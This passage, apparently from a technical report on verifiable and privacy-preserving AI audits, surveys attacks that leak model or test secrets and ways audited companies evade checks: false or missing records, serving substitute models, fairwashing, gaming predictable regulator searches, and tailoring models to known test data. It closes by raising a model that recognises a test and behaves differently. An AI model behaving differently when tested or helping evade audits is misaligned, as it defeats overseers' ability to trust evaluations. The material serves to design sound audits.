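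Such attacks are a realistic concern for simple scoring models, such as the earlier 47-parameter credit model. Releasing only group averages may not prevent them, because an auditor who supplies the test records can submit a group with one member. That group's approval rate is the model's decision on that record.

Outsiders have so far recovered general properties of large language models. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated a model's hidden dimension, *d*, which is the number of values it uses to represent each token. In its last step, the model multiplies these *d* values by a fixed grid of weights to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The lists of scores from different prompts can therefore vary in at most *d* independent ways, and an attacker who collects enough scores can estimate *d*.

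Earlier attacks of this kind relied on API functions that most providers have since restricted. The new attack needs only the probability of each word the model actually produces. Across 32 open models, its estimates of the hidden dimension were off by 23% on average. It also uses response times to estimate the number of layers and parameters, with an average error of about 53% for models above 3 billion parameters.

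However, the attack needs more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters. An audit with 1,000 prompts and 200-token replies produces 200,000 tokens, less than a millionth of that, and the auditor may never see the probabilities.

A single test score can reveal more. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity. A model can't work out the founding year of a little-known museum by reasoning, so it must have stored the answer, and larger models can store more facts. The paper used the relationship between score and size in 93 open models of known size to estimate the sizes of closed ones.

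When Li tested the method on open models he had left out of the calculation, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the true size and 86% were within a factor of three. A company that allows an audit of its model's factual knowledge could therefore reveal roughly how large the model is, even if only the percentage score is published. If the model often refuses to answer, the estimate will be too low.

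*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) also estimates a model's size from what it has memorized. It measures how well models predict the next word of widely copied texts, such as religious books and classic novels, and calculates a minimum size from the results.

Differential privacy does little to limit what the answers reveal, because it hides one record among many and an audit usually concerns one model. If the answer had to be almost equally likely for any two models, it would tell the auditor almost nothing about the one under test. The company can instead limit the number and precision of the answers. The leaks matter more for an unreleased model than for one already on sale, where the answers reveal little extra because anyone can run the same tests through the API.

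### What results reveal about a test

The auditor's secrets can leak too. Its queries may reveal what it suspects. For example, an insurer that receives five questions about one postcode can infer that the auditor suspects a problem there. Published results can also reveal the test data.

Some financial firms keep customers' race and sex from the people who build their models. A separate compliance team holds this information and gives the developers a fairness score for each model. *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2022) shows that the developers can work out the hidden information from these scores. They submit two models whose outputs differ for only one person, and the difference between the two scores reveals which group that person belongs to.

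In the insurer example, even a yes-or-no answer can reveal a claimant's group. The real decisions give a gap of 1/3 and the answer "yes". Suppose the insurer learns the result and repeats the audit with claim 5 changed to an approval. Both groups now have an approval rate of 2/3, so the answer becomes "no". If the claimant had been in group 1, the gap would have grown and the answer would have stayed "yes", so the insurer now knows that the claimant is in group 0.

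With *n* people in the test data, *n* suitable scores reveal everyone's group, and far fewer are enough if one group is much smaller than the other. Hamman and colleagues note that the same can happen when an outside auditor reports fairness scores to a company.

Their remedy is to add noise to the scores. An ordinary Laplace mechanism must add enough noise for the worst possible database, in which one group is so small that a single person can change the gap enormously. The researchers instead base the amount of noise on the actual database, without that choice revealing anyone's group. In their experiments, this gave more accurate scores than the ordinary mechanism with the same privacy guarantee.

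In a double-blind evaluation, the developer does not know the individual prompts, but it could still learn what kinds the test contains. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 12% of 1,000 hidden prompts. The developer then submits a version that differs only in refusing every question about nerve agents, and the figure falls to 9.5%, so at least 25 of the prompts must concern nerve agents. The auditor can prevent much of this by rounding its scores and limiting how many versions a developer may submit.

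### An exact audit or a private one

An auditor who needs an exact answer has good reasons to object to noise. A court may want to know whether the insurer treated 1,000 particular people unequally, and adding a random number to the answer weakens the evidence. The insurer could blame any unfavourable result on the noise. If it can see the result and demand a rerun by claiming a technical failure, it could also keep trying until the noise produces a result it likes.

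Noise distorts measurements of small groups the most, and these may be the groups most in need of an audit. In a group of 50 people with an *ε* of 0.1, the 95% range for the approval count extends 30 people, or 60 percentage points, in either direction, which is too wide to be useful.

The first argument for privacy is that the claimants usually had no say in the audit. Nobody can know which other facts a future auditor will combine with the exact answers, even if each answer may seem harmless alone. Dwork and Roth also question whether a method is good enough if it exposes only a few people, because those with unusual records may need privacy most.

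Exact answers are also less useful if the auditor wants to know about the insurer's general practice, because the 1,000 claims in each group are only a sample of the claims the insurer might receive. With approval rates near 60%, chance alone would produce a gap of up to about 0.043 in 95% of such samples, slightly more than the noise adds in the example. So even without noise, a gap of 0.01 would be no evidence of a general bias.

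For published statistics about large groups, the loss of accuracy is usually small enough to accept. The parties can choose *ε* by deciding in advance the smallest gap the audit must detect. To detect a gap of 0.01 reliably with an *ε* of 0.1, for example, they need about 7,400 claims per group, before allowing for chance differences between samples.

For a small group or a legal finding about particular people, an exact answer is easier to justify if it goes only to an auditor with a duty of confidentiality. A regulator could receive the exact gap in confidence and publish a noisy figure. The number of exact answers would still need a limit, because the regulator could combine them as easily as anyone else.

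## What if the audited party supplies false or incomplete data?

An exact answer is of little use if the records behind it are false. In the insurer's audit, if the insurer reports claim 5 as approved instead of refused, the gap closes and the auditor's answer changes from "yes" to "no".

Every cryptographic check still passes. With the earlier key of 37, the false decision gets the tag 37 × 1 = 37, which is the correct tag for an approval. In an enclave, the measurement matches because nobody has changed the program. If the insurer commits to the false decisions before the audit and then supplies those same decisions, they match the commitment, and a zero-knowledge proof about them is valid.

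The insurer does not know the claimants' groups, so it has to guess which decision to change. Changing the decision on claim 1, 2, 5 or 6 closes the gap, and changing it on claim 3 or 4 widens the gap, so a random choice succeeds four times out of six.

### Why no protocol can detect a false input

Cryptographers define security in a way that allows a party to lie about its input, a limit Yao had already noted. In his manuscript *Secure Multi-Party Computation*, Oded Goldreich lets a malicious party replace its input even in an imaginary version of the protocol that has an honest intermediary, and he adds that there is no way to speak of the "correct input" to a protocol.

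An honest insurer that approved claim 5 enters a 1. A dishonest insurer that refused the claim also enters a 1 and follows the protocol from then on. The intermediary receives the same six numbers from both. In a real protocol, the other parties' messages also look the same, because they depend only on the numbers entered and on random draws. Any test that flags the dishonest insurer with some probability must therefore flag the honest one with the same probability.

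Because a better protocol cannot solve this problem, the auditor needs evidence from outside the computation that can distinguish accurate, complete data from false or incomplete data, such as the refusal letter a claimant received.

### False records, missing records and a different model

Changing claim 5 creates a false record. The insurer could get the same result by leaving out records and entering only its three approvals, all of them genuine. Both approval rates would then be 1. It could also enter true and complete records of decisions made with one version of its software, while using a different version to decide new claims. The answer would then be correct for those records, but it would not describe the system that customers deal with.

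Facebook promised misinformation researchers data on how all its users interacted with posts and links, but the data it supplied covered only about half of its US users. It included only those who engaged with political pages enough to make their leanings clear. *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (Alba, 2021) revealed the omission after researchers had been using the data for two years.

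Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data* quotes a report that at least 110 researchers had received data with half the users missing. According to the report, the missing users were probably less polarised than Facebook's users overall, so studies using the data could have exaggerated political division on the site. Megan Squire, a researcher at Elon University, said that 47 people joined a call on which Facebook apologised, and that all their projects were at risk and some were "completely destroyed".

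Facebook blamed a technical error, according to Engadget. The Independent reports that the Italian researcher Fabio Giglietto found the gap by comparing the data with figures Facebook had published. A private query would not have revealed the gap, because the software would have computed a correct answer from data that covered only half of the users. Giglietto's comparison worked because Facebook's two sets of figures disagreed, but a company that wanted to deceive researchers could have made them agree.

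### Commitments before anyone announces an audit

A commitment proves only that the records have not changed since the insurer made it. Publishing one every night, whether or not anyone plans an audit, still makes cheating harder, because the insurer must commit months before it knows the auditor's question. It can't just change a few decisions to fit that question, and would need false records that stand up to questions about any group, region or period.

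Claimants can help check the records. If the commitment is a Merkle tree, the insurer can send each claimant the few fingerprints needed to confirm that the published set contains the right decision on their claim. Suppose the insurer falsifies or leaves out 500 claims and each claimant has a 1% chance of checking. The chance that nobody notices is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7%. This assumes that the insurer cannot predict who will check, and that claimants have a signed decision letter to prove their complaint. These checks do not detect invented claims, which have no real claimant to check them.

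### Signatures and second copies

An auditor can also require records that someone other than the insurer has signed. For example, the bank that pays approved claims could sign a record of each payment. The joint computation can verify the signatures without revealing the records, although this can slow it down significantly. A valid signature proves that the insurer has not altered the record since the bank signed it. The auditor still has to trust the bank, and the bank cannot confirm that a claim was refused, because a refused claim produces no payment.

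Signatures do not reveal missing records, because the insurer can leave out a signed record as easily as an unsigned one. But if the bank numbers its records in sequence, a missing number shows that a record is absent.

A second party's data can reveal such gaps. The agency in the example has labels for six claims. If the insurer enters only its three approvals, the program finds three labels without a matching decision and can stop the audit. It can also detect an invented claim, which would have no label. The agency cannot tell whether the insurer approved or refused a claim, so this check would miss the change to claim 5. The check also assumes that the agency's list is complete and that the agency does not collude with the insurer.

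AI developers often hold the only copy of the relevant data. No outsider has a full list of the documents in a company's training set or of the conversations its staff have with an unreleased model. An auditor can then check the company's data only against partial outside records, such as a publisher's record of the works it licensed to the company.

### Linking training, use and audit

*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, a system that uses receipts to stop companies from swapping data or models between stages.

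1. **Training.** Each data owner commits to its data. The computers that train the model commit to the finished model and to the random choices made in training. They then sign all the commitments or, if they worked on readable data, supply a zero-knowledge proof of the training. The data owners sign too. Together, these items form the training receipt.
2. **Use.** A customer who gets a prediction also gets a longer receipt, which adds commitments to the customer's input and the model's output. The model's owner signs it.
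3. **Audit.** The customer can later ask for an audit of that prediction. Everyone enters their data into a multi-party computation, which checks the signatures and compares each input with its commitment before it answers the question. If an input does not match, the computation stops and identifies the party responsible.

Suppose several banks jointly train a model, and the model rejects someone's loan application. The applicant could ask which bank's data influenced the decision most, or whether the model would have produced the same decision for a similar applicant.

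Comparing hidden data with a commitment is technically difficult because hashing data on secret shares is slow. Arc instead uses the data as the coefficients of a polynomial. The insurer's six decisions (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0) give *B* + *B*<sup>2</sup> + *B*<sup>4</sup>. After the insurer has entered its data, the parties pick a random value for *B*, say 3, and calculate 3 + 9 + 81 = 93 on their shares. This is fast because it takes only additions and multiplications by known numbers. The insurer must then prove that the polynomial it committed to also equals 93 when *B* is 3.

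If the insurer had committed to the true decisions but entered an approval for claim 5, the shares would give 93 + 3<sup>5</sup> = 336, which is 33 modulo 101. The insurer could not prove that the committed polynomial equals 33. In practice, the parties also add a random mask, because 93 alone reveals something about the decisions, and use a modulus so large that a false match is extremely unlikely.

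Lycklama and colleagues compared Arc with a version that hashes the data. The table shows how much time each adds to training on secret shares, with semi-honest parties on a fast local network.

| Model | Parameters | Training time | Added by Arc | Added by hashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income prediction | 3,000 | 119 seconds | 5 seconds | 545 seconds |
| Digit recognition | 431,000 | 123 minutes | 1.3 minutes | 2.9 hours |
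| Image recognition | 3.9 million | 15 hours | 4.1 minutes | 9.8 hours |
| BERT language model | 85 million | 5.4 days | 11 minutes | 1.1 days |

The receipts take up 496 bytes after training and 720 bytes for each prediction, whatever the size of the model. Checking a single prediction takes relatively longer, at least ten times as long as the prediction itself, but that is still only seconds for small models and minutes for BERT. The main obstacle is the slow underlying computation. Fine-tuning a small language model on 2,500 examples would take 5.4 days, extrapolating from a shorter run.

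Under Arc, an adversary that controls all the data owners, all the training computers and a model owner can still privately train another model on other data and produce a valid receipt for that model and data. An ordinary AI company fills all these roles. Its receipt would prove that the model came from some committed dataset, but not that the dataset was genuine or that the company had no other model. Arc therefore gives its strongest guarantees when several independent organisations train a model together.

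A receipt is still useful against a single company because the customer keeps it. The receipt shows which model and data the company committed to when it made the decision, so the company cannot replace them after a complaint. Any deception has to be in place before the customer receives the prediction.

### Checking the model that customers use

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes several ways a provider could serve a different model from the one it advertises. It could substitute a smaller model from the same family, a model from another family or a retrained version of the advertised model. An audited company could make the same substitutions after passing its audit.

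Attestable Audits, the enclave system described earlier, counters this by attaching to each reply a signed statement that links it to the audited model. The statement must also cover any hidden instructions and filters, because changing these alters the replies without changing the weights. A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the hardware. But even with FlashProve, proofs take so much computation that few companies would want to prove every reply.

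Proving a random sample of replies would take less work than proving every one. The company could commit to each reply as it sends it, and the auditor could later pick some at random and ask for proof that they came from the declared model. If 1% of the replies came from another model, the probability that a sample of 300 would miss them all is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. The company must not know in advance which replies the auditor will pick, and the auditor must count a missing proof as a failure.

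Without the company's cooperation, outsiders can only look for statistical differences in the replies. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) evaluates such a test on 16 models from 10 families and estimates what share of requests a service sends to a substitute. Diverting only a few requests is hard to detect, and *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that it saves money while leaving most replies untouched. An honest provider's replies may also differ slightly from the auditor's if it runs the right model with different software or settings.

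*API-TAIL* requires its test to flag an honest service at most 10% of the time. Testing 100 honest services could therefore produce about ten false alarms, so a positive result justifies investigation but doesn't prove cheating. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that tests based only on output are often not robust, because a provider can use prompts or edit the replies to hide differences between models.

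### Why absence is the hardest thing to show

A company can prove that it used a certain model by producing one valid record, but to prove that it used no other, it would have to account for everything it did. A signed receipt shows that a recorded process ran as agreed. Auditors have no receipt to check when a process goes unrecorded, such as when an employee overrules the claims software by email.

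One remedy is to make unrecorded decisions useless. If the law treated a refusal without a valid receipt as void, the insurer would gain nothing by refusing claims outside the audited system, and any claimant could spot a missing receipt. This works for decisions that affect outsiders, but not for a secret training run or a model used only by the company's staff, because nobody outside would expect a receipt.

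The periodic visits suggested for the auditor-in-a-box prototype could also uncover unrecorded systems that do the same job as the audited one, if the auditors search for them. Unannounced visits are better because a company that knows the date can switch off a hidden system beforehand, but any visit covers only what the auditors can see.

An inventory of computing power can limit how much a developer can hide. Suppose a developer has 10,000 AI chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and its records account for 96% of them. The other 288,000 chip-hours might be idle time, repairs or a secret project. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, and training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, those 288,000 chip-hours are enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on nearly a trillion tokens. The records would have to account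 for far more than 96% of the chip-hours to rule out a training run of that size.

This method is useful only for activities that need a lot of computing. A second scoring formula for insurance claims, for example, would run on a laptop, and retraining a large model to remove its safeguards takes far less computing than building the model.

Hardware records could make the inventory more reliable. At random moments, a chip could store a hash of the weights it is running, and inspectors could compare these hashes with the models the company has declared. They would have to trust that the company cannot alter the chip's log or feed it false information. They would also need a complete list of the company's chips. Manufacturers' sales records would help, but chips that the company rented abroad or bought through another firm might not appear in them, so the inventory could still be incomplete.

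### How nuclear inspectors approach the problem

Arms-control inspectors must similarly confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead without learning how it is built. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed comparing each object with a reference warhead. They published a refined version in 2014, with the technical report *A Zero Knowledge Protocol For Nuclear Warhead Verification*.

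In the refined method, the inspectors send a beam of neutrons through the object and count how many reach each detector. These counts would reveal the design, so the warhead's owner secretly preloads the detectors with the opposite pattern. If 400 of 1,000 neutrons would pass through the reference warhead to one detector, the owner preloads that detector with 600 counts. An identical warhead brings that detector and every other one to 1,000, so the inspectors learn only that the objects match.

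The owner could try to preload the detectors to suit a fake, so the inspectors decide at random which set of detectors to use with each object. Suppose the owner presents the real reference and nine identical fakes, with one set of detectors preloaded for the reference and nine for the fakes. The inspectors have a 1 in 10 chance of assigning the right set to the reference, in which case everything matches and the owner escapes detection. Otherwise there is a mismatch, and if the test misses a mismatch 10% of the time, the owner's total probability of escaping is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Repeating the test lowers this probability.

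In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the method on aluminium and steel cubes. A matching arrangement gave flat counts, as intended. The detectors clearly revealed three of four altered arrangements. The fourth, with one steel cube replaced by aluminium, gave a weaker signal that chance alone would produce about 1.3% of the time.

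All this shows only that the objects match the reference. A panel at Sandia National Laboratories examined the proposal and found no way to avoid needing a reference that inspectors have authenticated by other means (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015, *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*). The panel noted that even if all the objects the owner had ever declared were identical, they could all match an empty container.

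Philippe and colleagues suggest taking the reference from a missile or other delivery system that the inspectors choose from those in active service. This is persuasive because a state that fitted its missiles with dummies would weaken its own defence. The inspectors would then have to guard the reference so that nobody could swap it.

An AI auditor could choose its reference in the same way. It could pick a random server handling customers' requests and have that server's enclave report the hash of the weights, instead of accepting a model that the developer submits for testing. The developer has a commercial reason to give paying customers a model that works, much as a state has a military reason to arm its missiles.

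The developer can replace a model in minutes, so the auditor would have to recheck often that the model is genuine. Finding a genuine model on one server also does not show that the developer has no other model elsewhere, just as a genuine reference warhead does not show that a country has no undeclared ones.

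## What if the audited party behaves well only when tested?

Genuine data can still mislead an auditor if the company can predict which part the auditor will examine. Reuters described such a case in December 2025, using internal documents from Meta (republished in Carrier Management, 2025). According to the report, Japanese regulators were searching for scam advertisements in Meta's Ad Library, a public database of ads on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity.

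Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most often to find fraudulent ads. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found. Within a few months, they found fewer than 100 in a week, and none on the last four days. A Japanese legislator praised the decline, and Japan did not impose the verification rule. Meta then compiled keyword lists for other countries, "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

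Meta's spokesman Andy Stone denied that this was misleading, saying the company had also removed the ads from its platforms. The deletions probably protected some users. But the regulators were treating their searches as a test of the whole platform, and Meta had removed ads from the results it expected them to see.

### Why one interface is not enough

Suppose the insurer builds a special interface for the audit. The auditor submits claims, and the interface returns the decisions that the insurer's software supposedly makes. The insurer sees every claim and knows how the auditor measures fairness. If its real decisions would fail, it can return a different set that passes, a practice researchers call fairwashing.

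*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, by Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, proves that an auditor with only this interface cannot detect the deception. If no possible answers to a set of questions would pass, every company fails and the test is useless. Otherwise, a dishonest company can return passing answers that a fair company could also have given. In the six-claim example, the insurer would close the gap by reporting claim 5 as approved. Asking more questions does not help, because the insurer can alter those answers too.

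### Comparing the answers with what customers see

The auditor can catch the company by comparing its audit answers with a second source that the company does not manipulate, such as the website that ordinary customers use. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues report that researchers found significant differences between TikTok's official API and its public interface during the 2024 European Parliament elections. If the two sources should match exactly, a single mismatch is enough to raise suspicion.

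Often the sources do not match exactly even when the company is honest. For example, a hiring tool's audit interface might have a field for gender, while the public website accepts only a CV. The auditor could estimate gender from first names, and one simple rule is correct for 94.2% of the French names in the study. The auditor then checks whether there are more mismatches than the rule's errors would explain.

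In a simulated audit, a company used a model to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Women received the favourable prediction 24% as often as men, far below the 80% threshold used in US hiring guidelines. The company could pass the audit by changing about 32% of women's unfavourable predictions. An auditor that used 127 of its 750 queries for cross-checks had a 70% chance of detecting the changes.

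That figure is lower than the paper's formula suggests. With 127 comparisons, an honest company should produce about 7 mismatches and the dishonest one about 43, which would be easy to detect. The figure may be lower because the company changed only women's results, while the formula treats the changes as spread over all the queries.

The auditor must measure the accuracy of the name rule on independent data. If the company could persuade the auditor that the rule is right only 66% of the time, 43 mismatches would look normal. The company must also be unable to recognise the auditor among its customers. Auditors can make themselves harder to recognise by changing their internet addresses and imitating ordinary users.

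### Using answers the auditor already knows

An auditor without a second interface can use prior knowledge. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) suggests collecting cases with known correct answers, such as social media posts that a moderation system should clearly allow. If the company's answers contain more errors than a competent model would make, the auditor has reason to suspect manipulation.

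The auditor has to keep these cases secret, because a company that knows exactly what the auditor considers plausible can choose answers that are both plausible and fair. Public benchmarks are therefore poor evidence of how a dishonest company behaves.

A company can still cheat when the test cases are secret, because honest models also make mistakes. The researchers simulated dishonest companies using US census data and photographs of celebrities. The honest models were wrong in roughly 10% to 20% of cases, so the auditor had to tolerate a similar number of errors, and the company could hide its changes among them.

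Increasing the number of questions from 100 to 5,000 eliminated the hidden unfairness in only one of the four settings shown, recognising whether a person was smiling. This task is comparatively easy, so the auditor could set a strict limit on errors. In the other settings, more questions let the auditor measure the error rate more precisely but did not reduce the errors it had to allow.

### Repeating questions and auditing flexible models

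A company could also answer honestly during the audit and switch to another model afterwards. The auditor can discourage this by asking the same questions again later. To pass, the new model must give the same answers to those questions, but it can treat every other case differently.

Manipulation-proof auditing aims to limit how much the measured property could change after such a switch. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, show that this depends on how flexible the model is. For a model that can produce any pattern of answers, the range of possible demographic parity gaps has the width

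2 − (*s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>0</sub>),

where *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>0</sub> are the shares of the two groups that the auditor asked about. The width is 2 when the auditor asks nothing, because the gap can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. If the auditor asks about 100 of 1,000 people in each group, the width is still 1.8, since the model can treat the other 900 in any way.

The formula depends only on the two shares, so no choice of questions can do better than a random selection with the same shares. The same holds for models that can memorise any reasonably sized set of audit answers and follow a different rule elsewhere.

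A simple scoring formula leaves less room for manipulation, because changing its decision on one claim usually changes its decisions on similar claims. In tests on three public datasets, the auditor asked about 10% of the cases. Linear models left little room for manipulation on the two larger datasets. Tree-based models, which are more flexible, left nearly the full manipulation range of 2 on two of the three datasets. On the smallest dataset, with 395 students, even simple models could fit the data closely enough to become hard to audit.

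### Hiding the questions in a longer list

Most of these tricks are easier when the company can see the questions. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "oblivious" audit, in which the company does not learn which of its answers the auditor uses.

1. The auditor and the company agree on a long list of candidate cases.
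2. The company runs its model on every case and commits to the resulting table of answers.
3. The auditor chooses a random sample of cases and fetches their answers by private information retrieval (PIR).
4. The auditor calculates the gap from the sample.

The earlier PIR example used two servers that did not cooperate, but this one needs a single server. Suppose the table contains the insurer's decisions (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0) and the auditor wants the fourth. The auditor encrypts the list (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and sends it to the insurer. Homomorphic encryption lets the insurer multiply each decision by the matching encrypted number and add up the products without decrypting anything. The auditor decrypts the total and gets 1, the fourth decision. The insurer cannot tell where the 1 was in the encrypted list.

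The researchers use a version called VeriSimplePIR, which also lets the auditor check that the answers come from the committed table. After some preparation, fetching an entry from a 128-kibibyte table takes about a millisecond. A table of 2,000 yes-or-no answers would be far smaller, so speed is not an obstacle.

The company's secrets are less well protected than the auditor's. The paper states that the auditor learns only the answers in its sample, but ordinary PIR does not guarantee this. In the paper's system, each reply covers a whole column of the table, and each entry can hold several answers. A curious auditor could therefore read answers outside its sample, unless the parties use a stricter form of PIR.

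### What the hidden sample adds

To expose a false answer, the auditor needs check questions as well as a hidden sample. Check questions are cases in the sample for which the auditor has an independent answer, for instance from the company's public service. If the company has altered its answer to one of them, the auditor detects the manipulation.

Suppose the auditor examines 400 cases, half from each group, and the true gap is 0.01 above the tolerated level. If the company knows the 400 cases, it must change at least

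*m* = (*d* − *ε*) × *n*<sub>min</sub>

answers, rounded up. Here *d* is the true gap, *ε* is the tolerance, and *n*<sub>min</sub> is the size of the smaller group in the sample. Changing one answer moves a group's approval rate by 1/200, or 0.005, so two changes are enough.

Now suppose the auditor hides its 400 cases among 2,000 candidates, again with equal groups. The company cannot adjust only the sample, so it has to reduce the gap across the whole list. It also needs a safety margin, because a random sample may show a larger gap than the list does. The theorem in the paper gives the number of changes as

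*m* = (*d* − *ε* + √(2 ln(4/*δ*)/*n*<sub>min</sub>)) × *N*<sub>min</sub>,

rounded up. *N*<sub>min</sub> is the size of the smaller group in the list, and *δ* is the risk of failing that the company accepts. To pass with a probability of 95%, the company sets *δ* to 0.05. The safety margin is then √(2 × 4.38/200), or about 0.209, and the company changes (0.01 + 0.209) × 1,000 answers, which comes to about 220.

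With *k* check questions, the probability of detection is

1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)<sup>*k*</sup>,

where *n* is the number of answers among which the company spreads its changes, and *q* is the probability that the company fails to recognise a check question. For five check questions and a *q* of 0.8, the probability is 1 − (1 − 0.8 × 2/400)<sup>5</sup>, or about 2%, when the company knows the sample. With the hidden sample, it is 1 − (1 − 0.8 × 220/2,000)<sup>5</sup>, or about 37%.

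This comparison overstates the benefit, because the theorem gives a number of changes that is enough for the company to pass, not the smallest such number. A refined version in the paper's appendix lowers the number from 220 to 198.

The theorem also requires the company to bring the gap on the list down to *ε* − 0.209. The absolute gap cannot be negative, so the calculation works only if the tolerance *ε* is above about 0.21. It would not apply to the insurer's audit, which has a tolerance of 0.1.

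A company willing to risk failing the audit needs far fewer changes. Ten are enough to bring the gap on the list down to the tolerance, since 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. The gap in a random sample is then about equally likely to be above or below the tolerance, so the company passes about half the time. The table estimates the outcomes of several strategies, assuming approval rates near 50%, where chance has the largest effect.

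| Changed answers among 2,000 | Chance of passing the fairness test | Chance that five check questions detect a change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 0% |
| 10 | 50% | 2% |
| 84 | 95% | 16% |
| 220 | Almost 100% | 37% |

Even without cheating, the company has a 41% chance of passing, because 400 random cases are too few to measure an excess of 0.01 reliably. A company that wants a 95% chance of passing needs about 84 changes, which the auditor would detect 16% of the time. That detection rate is higher than 2%, but less than half of what the theorem suggests.

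Lengthening the candidate list hardly changes these percentages, because the number of changes needed grows with the list. Using 50 check questions instead of five helps much more, raising the chance of detecting the 84 changes from 16% to about 82%. But the auditor must obtain an independent answer to each question, so the method still depends on a second source.

### The experiment on three datasets

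Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to models trained on three public datasets: credit card customers, criminal defendants, and posts from Twitter. They assumed that the tolerance was half of each model's actual gap and that the company wanted an 80% chance of passing. The table gives three of their seven results, with 50 check questions.

| Dataset and groups | Changes, known sample | Changes, hidden sample | Detection, known sample | Detection, hidden sample |
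|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card customers, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Criminal defendants, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Twitter posts, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The numbers for Twitter are small because the groups are unequal in size. The smaller group makes up only about 8% of the candidate list, so each changed answer changes that group's rate a lot. The auditor can reduce this problem by including more cases from the smaller group.

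The researchers conclude that hiding the sample often roughly doubles the chance of detection, but much of this follows from their assumptions. In all seven settings, the tolerance is smaller than the safety margin in the theorem, so a company that doesn't know the sample cannot reach the required gap. The researchers assume that it then removes its gap completely. A company that knows the sample removes only half of its gap, so the company that doesn't know it changes twice as large a share of its answers.

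A company that aimed only for an 80% chance of passing would change fewer answers. For the criminal defendants, a standard approximation gives at most about 94 changes instead of 156, and 50 check questions would detect them about 75% of the time, only slightly better than the 68% for a known sample. The researchers also calculated these changes from the models' measured gaps and did not observe any company trying to cheat.

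Even with a hidden sample, the company knows the whole candidate list before it prepares its answers, so it could treat the cases on that list fairly and other customers' cases unfairly. Similarly, PIR could have concealed Japanese regulators' searches from Meta, but Meta could still have guessed that a regulator looking for scams might search for "guaranteed profit".

### Commit first, then test on fresh cases

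Even when an audit's cryptography is sound, a company can prepare for test data it knows in advance. In experiments from *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), certified models scored over 99% on the audit data but under 30% on fresh data of the same kind.

Their repair is to fix the order of events.

1. The company commits to its model.
2. The auditor then draws new test cases at random from the population that the audit is about.
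3. The company gives a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model meets the agreed standard on those cases.

The company commits to its model before anyone draws the test cases, so it cannot tailor the model to them. The test cases therefore give a random sample of the model's behaviour, and the auditor can calculate how far the result may be from the true value.

Suppose the committed model makes errors on 5% of 1,000 fresh cases. The probability that the error rate in a sample of *n* cases is at least *δ* below the true rate is at most *e*<sup>−2*nδ*²</sup>. Setting this bound to 0.05 gives *δ* = √(ln 20/2,000), or about 0.039. The auditor can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 8.9%.

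Luck and colleagues use a stricter version, 2*e*<sup>−2*nδ*²</sup>, which covers deviations in both directions and gives an upper limit of 9.3%. Both formulas give conservative limits because they hold for any error rate. An exact calculation for 50 errors in 1,000 cases gives about 6.3%.

For higher confidence, the researchers suggest 10,000 cases with a *δ* of 0.02, or 40,000 with a *δ* of 0.01. Either choice keeps the probability of a misleading sample below 0.1%. The auditor has to weigh this precision against the effort of collecting the cases and proving the model's answers to them.

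The order matters in practice because many designs do not specify it. Luck and colleagues examined nine earlier certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Several of the papers did not state whether the company must commit before it sees the test data, or suggested using public datasets.

If the company has seen the test cases, the auditor also has to replace them after each audit so that the company can't prepare its next model for them. A double-blind evaluation keeps the cases hidden, so the auditor can replace them less often, although the company can gradually infer their contents from repeated scores.

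A company might also submit several models in the hope that one passes. If each of 20 bad models has a 5% chance of passing on its own fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. The audit agreement should therefore limit the number of attempts or require the auditor to publish the failures.

The 9% limit applies to the average over all cases, and a small group can fare much worse. If only 50 of the 1,000 cases come from such a group, the margin for its error rate is about 17 percentage points instead of 4. The sample must also resemble the cases that the model will handle later. If the insurer starts selling a new kind of policy, the old result is little evidence about those claims.

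The repair works less well for claims about how a company trained its model, such as a promise that the training protected people's privacy. The company chooses the training data, so the auditor cannot simply draw a fresh sample. Luck and colleagues suggest that the people whose records the company uses could sign them individually, but leave the design of such a system to future work.

A commitment also protects customers only if the company serves them the committed model, which requires separate safeguards against substitution.

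### When the model recognises the test

An AI model may behave differently in a test even if nobody at the company is cheating. PIR, secret shares and enclaves can hide a question from the company's staff, but the model has to process the question to answer it. If the wording or the situation looks artificial, the model can respond differently.

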